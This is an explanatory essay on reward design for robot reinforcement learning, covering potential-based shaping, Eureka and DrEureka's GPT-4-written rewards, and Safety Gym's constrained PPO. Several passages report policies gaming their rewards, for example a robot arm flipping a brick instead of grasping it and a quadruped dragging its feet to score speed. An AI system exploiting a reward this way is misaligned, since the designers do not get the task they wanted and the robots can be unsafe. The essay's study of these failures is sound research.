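The baseline reward gives up to 10 per step for matching the commanded horizontal velocity and up to 5 for matching the turning rate. Small penalties discourage high torque and abrupt changes in the joint targets. Two more penalties act as soft limits, which the nine ANYmal terms lacked. One starts when a joint reaches 80 per cent of its maximum torque, and the other when it reaches 90 per cent of its range. An episode ends with a penalty of 100 if the robot hits itself, tilts by about 45 degrees, or moves or spins too fast.

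With this reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues suspect that this stance gave it sideways stability early in training. The robot kept running this way, even though the stance often ended episodes early during fast turns.

They then added three shaping rewards, extra terms that guide training without being part of the task. The robot could earn up to 5 per step for an upright torso, up to 2 for keeping its body 0.6 m above the ground, and up to 4 for holding its legs symmetrical and untwisted. Together these terms could add up to 11 per step, compared with 15 for the task.

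### What happens at ten times the weight

In the sweep, Jeon and colleagues added one shaping reward at a time to the baseline reward. They judged each policy only by its baseline reward, so a larger shaping weight could not raise the score by itself. As the weights grew, the policies satisfied the posture rewards better but earned less baseline reward. The upright-torso term reduced the baseline reward most. Jeon and colleagues plot these losses without giving numerical values, but the published weights suggest how large the conflict between the rewards was.

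Let *e* be the velocity error in metres per second, θ the tilt of the torso and *w* the weight of the upright term. If both terms use the published scale of 0.5, the relevant part of the reward is

$$r = 10\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{0.5}\right) + w\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sin^2\theta}{0.5}\right).$$

A runner's torso leans into turns and rocks with every stride. At the tuned tilt-penalty weight of 5, a 15-degree tilt lowers the reward by 0.63 per step, as much as a velocity error of 0.18 m/s. At a weight of 50, the same tilt lowers it by 6.3, as much as an error of 0.70 m/s. A humanoid that kept its torso upright by running 0.6 m/s too slowly would then earn more reward than one that ran at the target speed with a 15-degree tilt.

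Even at the tuned weights, policies trained with the three posture rewards ended with slightly less baseline reward than policies trained without any shaping, but they ran with straighter legs and tracked the commanded velocity most closely.

### Rewarding the change in posture

The alternative form is potential-based shaping, whose theory Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state. The reward added for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

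$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Jeon and colleagues used each posture reward as a potential. The robot then gains reward when its torso becomes more upright and loses reward when it leans, whereas the direct form pays it at every step for being upright.

Over a run of *T* steps, almost everything in the sum of these added rewards cancels:

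$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel. If Φ is bounded and the run never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. *V* and *Q* both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage *Q* − *V*, from which PPO learns, also stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the problem, this kind of shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

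Without a potential, an added reward can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential, single steps around a loop can still earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

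In an example with γ = 0.9, two robots start in the same state and run for three steps, after which the episode ends in a state with zero potential. One leans and runs well, while the other stays upright and runs less well.

| | Leaning run | Upright run |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward at each step | 10, 10, 10 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Potential of the four states | 5, 4, 6, 0 | 5, 8, 10, 0 |
| Added reward at each step | −1.4, 1.4, −6 | 2.2, 1, −10 |
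| Discounted sum of the added rewards | −5 | −5 |
| Return from the task alone | 27.1 | 21.7 |
| Return with potential-based shaping | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Return with each state's potential paid directly | 40.6 | 42.0 |

For example, the leaning robot's added reward for its first step is 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4. Potential-based shaping lowers both returns by 5, so the difference between them stays the same. Adding the potential itself to the reward gives the upright run a higher return, even though it does worse at the task.

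### Where the guarantee weakens

If a run stops early, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the final state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original one. If the simulator cut off both runs in the table after two steps, the term would add 0.81 × 6 = 4.9 to the leaning robot's return and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the upright robot's. The leaning robot's lead would shrink from 3.8 to 0.6, and larger potentials would put the upright robot ahead.

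*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ with the usual fix, which sets the potential of every final state to zero. For time-outs, the correction Rudin's team used should have a similar effect if the critic is accurate, because the critic's estimate of the missing future reward already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term.

Jeon and colleagues departed from the theory in another way. Discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the returns. A little algebra shows the effect of this change:

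$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term is exact potential-based shaping, and the remainder is a direct reward at one hundredth of the weight. Because of the remainder, the policy is no longer strictly invariant, but the bias is tiny. The upright term had a tuned weight of 1 in this form, so at ten times that weight the remainder adds at most 0.1 per step, compared with up to 50 for the direct form at ten times its own tuned weight.

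The theorem concerns how policies rank, and it does not guarantee that PPO finds the best one. With potential-based shaping, the humanoid stopped turning its legs inward. Jeon and colleagues report the inward stance whenever they describe training on the baseline reward, even though the two rewards have almost the same best policy. At least one of the two gaits must therefore be suboptimal.

Potential-based shaping can also remove rewards that a robot needs in order to learn. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) compares the two algorithms on a space robot that must bring both its arms to their targets. The direct reward allowed the robot to collect a high return by lingering near the targets without finishing the task. Switching to a potential-based reward removed the return from lingering, but success fell from 84 to 54 per cent for SAC and from 10 per cent to zero for PPO, over five random seeds.

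### Easier tuning with little gain in speed

Jeon and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three rewards: baseline only, direct shaping and potential-based shaping. All three reached similar performance within 1,000 updates. Potential-based shaping ended slightly higher and reached that level slightly sooner, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. Earlier studies had reported much faster learning, mostly on grid worlds and other small problems.

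The theory suggests a likely explanation. Shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, so it can help only while the critic's estimates are still poor. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved a related result for methods that learn *Q*: adding the shaping reward leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the starting values of *Q*. Such a head start helps most when the task reward is rare, but the humanoid already received a reward for its velocity at every step.

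The larger benefit was easier tuning, because performance across the sweep varied much less with the weight of a potential than with the weight of a direct reward. The comparison is not quite even, since the upright term's tuned weight was 5 in the direct form and 1 in the potential form. The paper also does not report the number of seeds for each point. The algebra above is still a good reason to believe the result.

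Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential-based form wherever possible. That advice suits rewards that guide learning, but it would be a mistake for safety penalties. A collision penalty written as a potential would cancel over the run, so the best policy would collide as often as with no penalty. The height reward shows a milder version of this problem. With a target of 0.60 m, the directly shaped robot ran at an average height of 0.596 m and the potential-shaped one at 0.639 m. An error of about four centimetres is harmless if the target is only a suggestion, but it could matter under a low ceiling. Jeon and colleagues kept their torque and joint-limit penalties in the direct form.

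### Why a gait can switch

Changing a reward weight can adjust a gait smoothly, for example by lowering the feet a little, or replace it with a different gait. Suppose a bouncing gait earns a task return of 10 and accumulates 6 units of some penalty, while a trot earns 9 and accumulates 4. With a penalty weight *w*, their totals are 10 − 6*w* and 9 − 4*w*, so the trot scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.5. If intermediate gaits stumble and score lower than both, the best policy switches abruptly from the bounce to the trot at that weight.

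Changing the weights can also change a robot's gait without reinforcement learning. *Trajectory Optimization Through Contacts and Automatic Gait Discovery for Quadrupeds* (2016) computes motions for a four-legged robot directly from a model of its physics. The robot first galloped and then changed to a trot. With a higher penalty on body motion, it trotted the whole way.

In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed similar switches with PPO on a Unitree Go1. They added a reward for using little energy per distance travelled and varied its weight. At a weight of zero, the robot bounced at every speed, with all four feet landing almost together. At 1.0, it walked at up to about 1.1 m/s, trotted at up to 1.7 m/s, and above that trotted with moments when all four feet were in the air. The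 physical robot showed the same sequence. At 1.5, the simulated robot stood still whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s, because the reward for saving energy outweighed the reward for following the command.

Liang and colleagues showed that the weight determines the gait, but they tested weights half a unit apart, so their results don't show how sharp the boundaries between gaits are. They think the weight doesn't need very precise tuning, since 1.0 worked in all their experiments, including one with a simulated ANYmal.

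PPO also makes it hard to find the reward weight at which the robot switches gaits. It explores close to the robot's current movements, so a gait that appears early in training tends to persist even if another would earn more reward. Near the weight at which two gaits earn equal reward, the random seed may determine which one the robot learns, and an average over runs with different seeds would then describe neither gait.

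### How seeds confuse the comparison

Jeon and colleagues trained each reward design ten times, which gives an idea of the noise between runs. The variance of the final baseline reward was 1.9 with direct shaping, 2.0 with the baseline reward alone and 0.9 with potential-based shaping. At a variance of 1.9, two runs with identical weights typically differ by about 1.6 points, so anyone who changes a weight and trains once could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the weight. The lower variance with potential-based shaping is also uncertain. With ten runs per group, one variance would have to be about four times the other to pass the usual 5 per cent test, and here it is only about twice as large.

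Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, had a coding agent run more than 70 PPO experiments on a simulated quadruped, usually changing one weight at a time in the later ones. Stronger penalties on tilt and body-height deviation improved velocity tracking up to a weight of −10 each, but training failed at −12. The same two weights of −10 had failed in an earlier experiment, in which every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground. That experiment penalized contact forces five to ten times as heavily as the later ones, so whether a weight works can depend on the other weights in the reward.

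The smaller differences they report are hard to trust. They count halving the weight of a gait reward from 1.0 to 0.5 as an improvement, yet the velocity errors were 0.27 and 0.271. They also report that the best setting reproduced its error of 0.263 on several graphics cards. Agreement to three decimals suggests that the runs shared a random seed, which would make this evidence that the software is repeatable, not that the setting is reliably better. Simulator crashes also ended many runs, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to one weight.

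A higher total reward does not necessarily mean better running. In one of their comparisons, raising the two tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4 increased the total from 153 to 174, but the velocity error also grew slightly, from 0.263 to 0.282. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between reward and performance within a single training process, averaged over ten seeds. The hand-designed reward kept rising, but task success stopped improving after 30 million steps. The robot had learned to grasp before it was close enough, which often made it tip over.

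*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses a single set of reward weights for a large collection of generated robots with different bodies. All penalties start at zero and grow during training, which makes the exact values less important. The weights also worked for the humanoids, but four weights needed changes to improve the style of the gait.

### Penalties that stop a robot arm from acting

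In robots that handle objects, an excessive penalty often produces a policy that does nothing. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot had to press a button under a much larger collision penalty than before. With an existing training method, every policy avoided touching the button and earned almost no reward. Under the same penalty, policies that started from movements already close to success did press it. Pressing the button was therefore still worthwhile, and the penalty had only kept the other policies from learning to do it.

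*Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a flying robot trained to hook an object. The reward function gave the hooking rewards a total weight of 0.6 and included a penalty on changes between successive actions. With penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0, the robot learned the task only at 0.02, and even there training later became unstable. When the penalty ignored changes below a threshold, the robot succeeded at all three weights. The threshold probably works because the robot can move gently without being penalized, so a larger weight no longer makes staying still the better choice.

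## Reward functions written by engineers and by language models

A reward can fail because a weight is too large, as with the humanoid's posture terms, or because the designer misjudged what behaviour the terms would produce together. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To see how well this works, the researchers then watched 30 experts design a reward for a small task.

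### Thirty experts and four numbers

The task was Hungry Thirsty, which involves no robot, only a simulated grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, an agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent at every step. The agent's score is the number of steps it spends without hunger.

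The participants, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so that an unlucky training run could not affect the result. For 53 per cent of the experts, that policy scored below the best possible in at least one arrangement of food and water.

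One expert assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step without risk, even though the ranking looks reasonable. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching it before thirst returns, and each hungry, thirsty step on the way back gives a reward of −1. Going back and forth between food and water earns close to zero per step on average.

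Most of the experts (83 per cent) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. But over many steps, an agent may earn more by staying in a mildly good state than by trying to reach an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate in this way. Almost all the experts also rewarded intermediate states, although every available algorithm could have learned from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

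### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also be overfitted to a learning algorithm, meaning it works well with the algorithm and settings its designer used but worse than some alternative across a wider range of them. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards with Q-learning, a method that learns *Q*(s,a) and picks the action with the highest value. They ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise, kept the agent fed for about 87,000 to 102,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8 but for only 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99.

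Booth and colleagues also compared algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts had tried. The correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method, and −0.04 between PPO and DDQN, which learns *Q* with a neural network. Chance accounts for some of this disagreement, since each reward had only ten runs per algorithm. The largest differences held up when they repeated those comparisons with many more runs.

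Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. One of them tried a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for 138,092 steps, then submitted one that kept it fed for only 1,031. However, the test counted an expert as overfitting if any earlier reward clearly beat the final one under any of three standard algorithms, including algorithms the expert had not chosen. The percentage therefore probably overstates how many experts harmed their own results.

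Overfitting also matters for comparisons between robot-learning algorithms. Sabatini's team, for example, trained SAC on rewards that engineers had designed for PPO, which may have put SAC at a disadvantage.

### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) used extensions of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. DDPG is an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution. A critic that learns *Q* indicates how to change that action.

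The arm almost never stacked the bricks by chance, so it learned nothing when rewarded only for stacking them. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 per time step when its fingers are near the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. The team meant the 3 cm rule to detect a grasp, assuming the brick could get that high only if the arm was holding it.

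During development, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead. Popov and colleagues explain that the program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. DeepMind (2020) later described this as a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. According to a reply in the comments on *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, the arm received a fixed reward whenever the bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Turning the brick over raised that face without grasping it.

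At the published reward values, flipping a brick would earn at most 37.5 over an episode of 150 steps, while stacking the bricks halfway through would earn 75 from the second half alone. Stacking would still have been the better policy, but the arm stopped at flipping because flipping was easier to discover.

With another version of the reward, the arm learned to hold the brick and never stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Potential-based shaping would remove the steady reward for holding. Popov and colleagues also avoided intermediate rewards by starting episodes at random points along successful attempts by an already trained policy. The arm then learned from the stacking reward alone, within a million steps.

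### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, GPT-4, for the trial and error of designing rewards. The model receives a written description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, and PPO trains a policy in simulation with each one. A separate task score, called the fitness function, then ranks the policies. On 20 of the tasks, this score records only success or failure.

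GPT-4 next receives the winning code and training statistics, which list the value of every reward term and the task score at several points during training. For example, if a term has barely changed, PPO may be unable to improve it, and GPT-4 can rewrite or remove it. GPT-4 then proposes 16 new versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. Without the statistics on individual terms, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

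Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, from quadrupeds to pairs of human-like hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent, or 24 of 29 tasks, appears to include ties, because they also report that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other.

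The PPO settings had been chosen to work well with the human rewards, which favours the humans in the comparison with Eureka. But Eureka searched through hundreds of rewards for the one with the highest task score, the same score used in the final comparison, while the human designers had no such search. The winning rewards may also be overfitted to PPO, since every candidate had to succeed with it.

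Keeping the task score separate prevents a candidate from winning just because its reward gives out large numbers. It does not protect anything that the score leaves out. One reward printed in the paper, for turning an object in a robot hand, includes a penalty on the object's rotation speed ω:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.2\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}\quad\text{if }\omega>0.5,\text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

This penalty gets smaller as the object spins faster. It is 0.2 just above the threshold of 0.5, 0.016 at 1, and 0.001 at 1.5, so a policy can avoid nearly all of it by spinning the object quickly. A score that records only success would not reveal the mistake unless fast spinning also made the task fail. An engineer could find the mistake by reading the code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents for the physical world, cites a survey that counts this readability among the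 strengths of generated rewards.

Ma and colleagues recognise that a task score may not capture what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward from these comments. Most of the 20 users who compared videos preferred the new gait to the original Eureka policy's, even though the new one was slightly slower. The researchers also considered the new gait safer and more stable, but the users' votes did not measure falls or joint loads.

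### A safety instruction in the prompt

The policies in *Eureka* ran only in simulation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for physical robots in *DrEureka*, again using GPT-4 and PPO. They noted that selecting rewards by a simulated task score tends to discard those with safety terms, because a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. They therefore added a safety instruction to the task description.

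For the Unitree Go1, the task was to run forward at 2 m/s. The instruction asked for a steady, stable policy with small changes between actions. It also specified a torso height of 0.34 m, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4 turned these requests into a product of five factors:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5g}\cdot L\cdot e^{-0.1d},$$

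where *v* is the forward speed, *h* the torso height, *g* a measure of tilt and *d* the size of the change in the joint targets. *L* is 0 if any joint is outside its limits and 1 otherwise.

A reward that multiplies its terms trades safety against speed differently from the sums in earlier sections. A height error of 5 cm lowers the reward by 22 per cent, as much as a speed error of 0.25 m/s. A joint outside its limits reduces the reward for that step to zero, however fast the robot moves. The reward is also never negative, so the robot cannot gain by falling, as the standing Unitree robot could.

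GPT-4 included what the instruction mentioned, but left out several penalties in the human-written reward:

| Reward term | Human-written | GPT-4, no safety instruction | GPT-4, safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Change in joint targets | yes | yes | yes |
| Torso height | yes | no | yes |
| Body tilt | yes | no | yes |
| Joint limits | yes | no | yes |
| Torque | yes | no | no |
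| Joint acceleration | yes | no | no |
| Collisions | yes | no | no |

To test the instruction, Ma and colleagues repeated the search without it. The resulting reward combined forward speed with penalties on changes in the joint targets and on the body's rotation:

$$r = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,|a_t-a_{t-1}| - 0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert .$$

This formula does not penalise contact between the body and the ground, so PPO found a gait that dragged three feet and the hip along the floor. The policy reached 1.83 m/s in simulation, but the physical robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the safety instruction, the policy ran at 1.70 m/s in simulation and 1.21 m/s on the robot. Neither policy was trained with randomised physics, so randomisation could not explain the difference.

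Ma and colleagues selected the winning reward by summing exp(−(*v* − 2)²/0.25) over all steps, a task score that depends only on speed. At the average simulated speeds, the dragging gait scores 0.89 per step and the normal one 0.70. If both rewards had been candidates in a single search, this score would have selected the one that failed on the robot. The instruction makes safety terms more likely to appear in the candidates, but the selection can still favour candidates whose safety terms are weak.

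Removing the instruction took away the target height, the level body and the joint limits, all of which describe a normal gait, along with the mention of safety. The experiment therefore shows that a paragraph of engineering advice mattered, but not whether GPT-4 would have produced a usable reward if asked only to be safe.

### Results on physical robots

DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose how widely to randomise the simulated physics. The researchers first run the trained policy with one parameter changed at a time and record the range in which it still works. GPT-4 then picks a narrower range within that one. The policy worked with friction values from 0 to 10, for example, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 in one case. GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers trained policies on each set and tested them on a five-metre track.

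| Reward and randomised physics | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka reward, human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka reward, GPT-4's ranges without the preliminary test | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |

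On average, DrEureka's policies were about a quarter faster than the human-designed one. The average is a fairer comparison than the best result, because the researchers could identify the best of the 16 sets only by running them all on the robot. However, the human-designed policy had trained to follow a range of commanded speeds, while DrEureka's had trained only for 2 m/s. With the human-designed randomization ranges, the generated reward gave almost the same speed as the human one, so most of the gain may come from DrEureka's choice of ranges.

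The last row shows that a good reward does not by itself guarantee a safe policy. The reward was the same as in the successful runs, but GPT-4 had to choose ranges without the preliminary test. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor-protection cutoff. Testing policies on the robot also carries some danger, because DrEureka cannot predict in simulation which ones are fit to run on it.

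Ma and colleagues also had a robot hand turn a cube as far as it could in 20 seconds. The hand turned the cube 9.4 radians with the best generated design, compared with 3.2 with the human one. The generated designs averaged 4.7 radians, but with them the hand held the cube for only 16.3 seconds on average, while with the human design it never dropped the cube. The human reward included penalties for torque and mechanical work that GPT-4's reward lacked.

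For a new task, balancing on a yoga ball, GPT-4 was prompted to put safety above performance and to penalize movements that could burn out the motors. In one revision, it raised the weight on smooth actions from 0.1 to 0.5 and changed the height term. The average task score during training rose from 115 to 407, but because GPT-4 made both changes at once, it is unclear from the log which one helped. In the laboratory, the physical Go1 stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, with a person holding a strap to keep it from falling. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes.

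These results are good evidence that generated rewards can work on hardware, but the tests mostly measured task performance. The closest thing to a separate safety measurement is a plot of hip torques on the physical Go1, in which policies trained with GPT-4's randomisation ranges used less torque than policies trained with the full ranges from the preliminary test. Both groups had the same reward, so the plot is evidence for narrower randomisation but does not show whether GPT-4's reward strains the motors more or less than the human one.

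### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have changed how the search works. REvolve adds human feedback, and R\* searches for the structure of a reward and adjusts its parameters. *ROOT* (2026), which cites both, searches for rewards that match a behaviour the user specifies. Khandelwal and Gupta's coding agent belongs to the same line of work, although it mostly adjusted the weights of an existing reward.

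Evidence from hardware has grown more slowly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* still cites DrEureka's results on the Go1 as evidence on whether generated rewards transfer to physical robots. DrEureka used GPT-4, which is now an old model, so those results do not show how well current models would choose safety terms.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tests generated rewards on data from a physical robot without deploying a trained policy. People remotely controlled a mobile robot with arms through three tasks, such as picking up a cube, and the researchers checked whether each reward function gave successful attempts a higher average reward than failed ones. The successful attempt scored higher in about 96.5 per cent of the pairs. The researchers chose this method partly to avoid the hardware risks of running a simulation-trained policy on the robot.

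The test shows that the rewards can detect success in human-controlled movements. It is weaker evidence that they are safe to optimise, because the operators were trying to do the task, not to maximise the reward. Popov's grasping reward might well have passed this test, since an operator who wants to stack a brick has no reason to turn it upside down.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a work called BIRD quantifies reward hacking. Such a measure could detect a policy that earns a high reward without completing the task. But a robot can also complete its task while overloading a joint, and detecting that requires measuring the load on the joint.

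## Safety Gym: fixed penalties compared with adaptive ones

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The short route earns a task reward of 10, but the robot collides on 5 per cent of its trips. The long route earns 8 and has no collisions. If the reward includes a fixed penalty λ for each collision, the short route is worth 10 − 0.05λ on average, which equals 8 at λ = 40. The best policy always takes the short route if λ is below 40 and always takes the long route if λ is above 40.

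Suppose the designer can accept collisions on 2 per cent of trips. A policy that takes the short route 40 per cent of the time reaches this limit exactly and earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, the most that any policy within the limit can earn. No fixed penalty reliably selects this policy. With a penalty of exactly 40, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 8, so training does not favour the 40 per cent mixture over any other.

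### How the multiplier moves

After each batch, PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier from the measured cost *C* and the budget *d*:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. The maximum keeps λ from going below zero, where it would reward collisions. The algorithm usually has a second critic, which predicts future cost.

Take η = 200, a starting value of 31, and a policy that always picks the better route at the current multiplier. The short route exceeds the budget by 0.03, so each update with it adds 6. The long route stays 0.02 below the budget, so each update with it subtracts 4. The multiplier climbs from 31 to 37 and 43, and then repeats this cycle:

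| Multiplier | Better route | Collision rate | Reward | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | long | 0% | 8 | −4 |
| 39 | short | 5% | 10 | +6 |
| 45 | long | 0% | 8 | −4 |
| 41 | long | 0% | 8 | −4 |
| 37 | short | 5% | 10 | +6 |

Averaged over the cycle, the robot collides on 2 per cent of trips and earns 8.8, as the designer wanted, but no single policy among the five achieves this. Two of them collide two and a half times as often as the budget allows, and the other three leave the budget unused. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets one of these two kinds. A smaller step size doesn't help much. With η = 2, the multiplier stays within 0.1 of 40, but the policy still switches between the routes.

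### Eighteen tasks with a cost limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compares PPO-Lagrangian with other algorithms on simulated robots. The tasks come from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a software suite for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train.

The suite has three robots. Point slides and turns on a flat surface, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a quadruped with three controls per leg. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. It should avoid marked danger areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Each combination of robot and task has two obstacle densities, which makes 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes in every episode, so a policy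 cannot memorise a safe path.

Any time step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, whether the robot enters a danger area or hits a gremlin. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode, or 2.5 per cent of the steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per task.

The table gives results averaged over all 18 tasks, with ordinary PPO set to 1. Excess cost is the amount above 25 at the end of training, and cost rate is the average cost per step throughout training. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, appears both alone and with a multiplier.

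| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

If PPO's cost on a task were 125 per episode, these averages would imply a cost of about 28 for PPO-Lagrangian and 84 for CPO. PPO-Lagrangian removed almost all the excess cost but also lost three quarters of the return.

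Much of that loss came from Doggo. Ordinary PPO taught the quadruped to walk and reach goals. With the multiplier, its normalised return was 0.0, compared with 0.35 for Point and 0.37 for Car. Its excess cost was also low, but this is weak evidence of safe walking, because a robot that hardly travels seldom hits anything. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe locomotion.

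The experiment did not test a nonzero fixed penalty. Ordinary PPO was trained on a reward that ignored cost, which amounts to a penalty of zero. The results therefore show that an adaptive penalty is much safer than none, but not that it works better than a well-chosen fixed one. The paper's case against fixed penalties rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. It argues that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the robot safe while it learns.

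The last point applies to PPO-Lagrangian too, since its multiplier grows only after the policy has exceeded the budget. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that algorithms which discard their data, as PPO does, must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, argues that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do helps, despite the criticism that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. The paper offers this as a conjecture, and the benchmark doesn't test it.

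### Why CPO exceeded the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) did surprisingly poorly in these results. It extends TRPO and tries to satisfy the constraint at every update, not just at the end of training. Achiam, one of the three researchers, had developed CPO with other colleagues in 2017, so he had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

For each update, CPO replaces the return and the cost with straight-line approximations around the current policy. Let Δ be the change in the policy's parameters, *g* the gradient of the return, *a* the gradient of the cost, and *c* the current cost minus the budget. CPO solves

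$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^{\top}\Delta + c \le 0\quad\text{and}\quad \Delta^{\top}H\Delta \le \delta .$$

The first constraint requires the predicted cost to be within the budget. The second is the trust region, which uses a matrix *H* to approximate the KL divergence between the old and new policies. When a solution exists, the step points in the direction

$$H^{-1}(g - \nu a),$$

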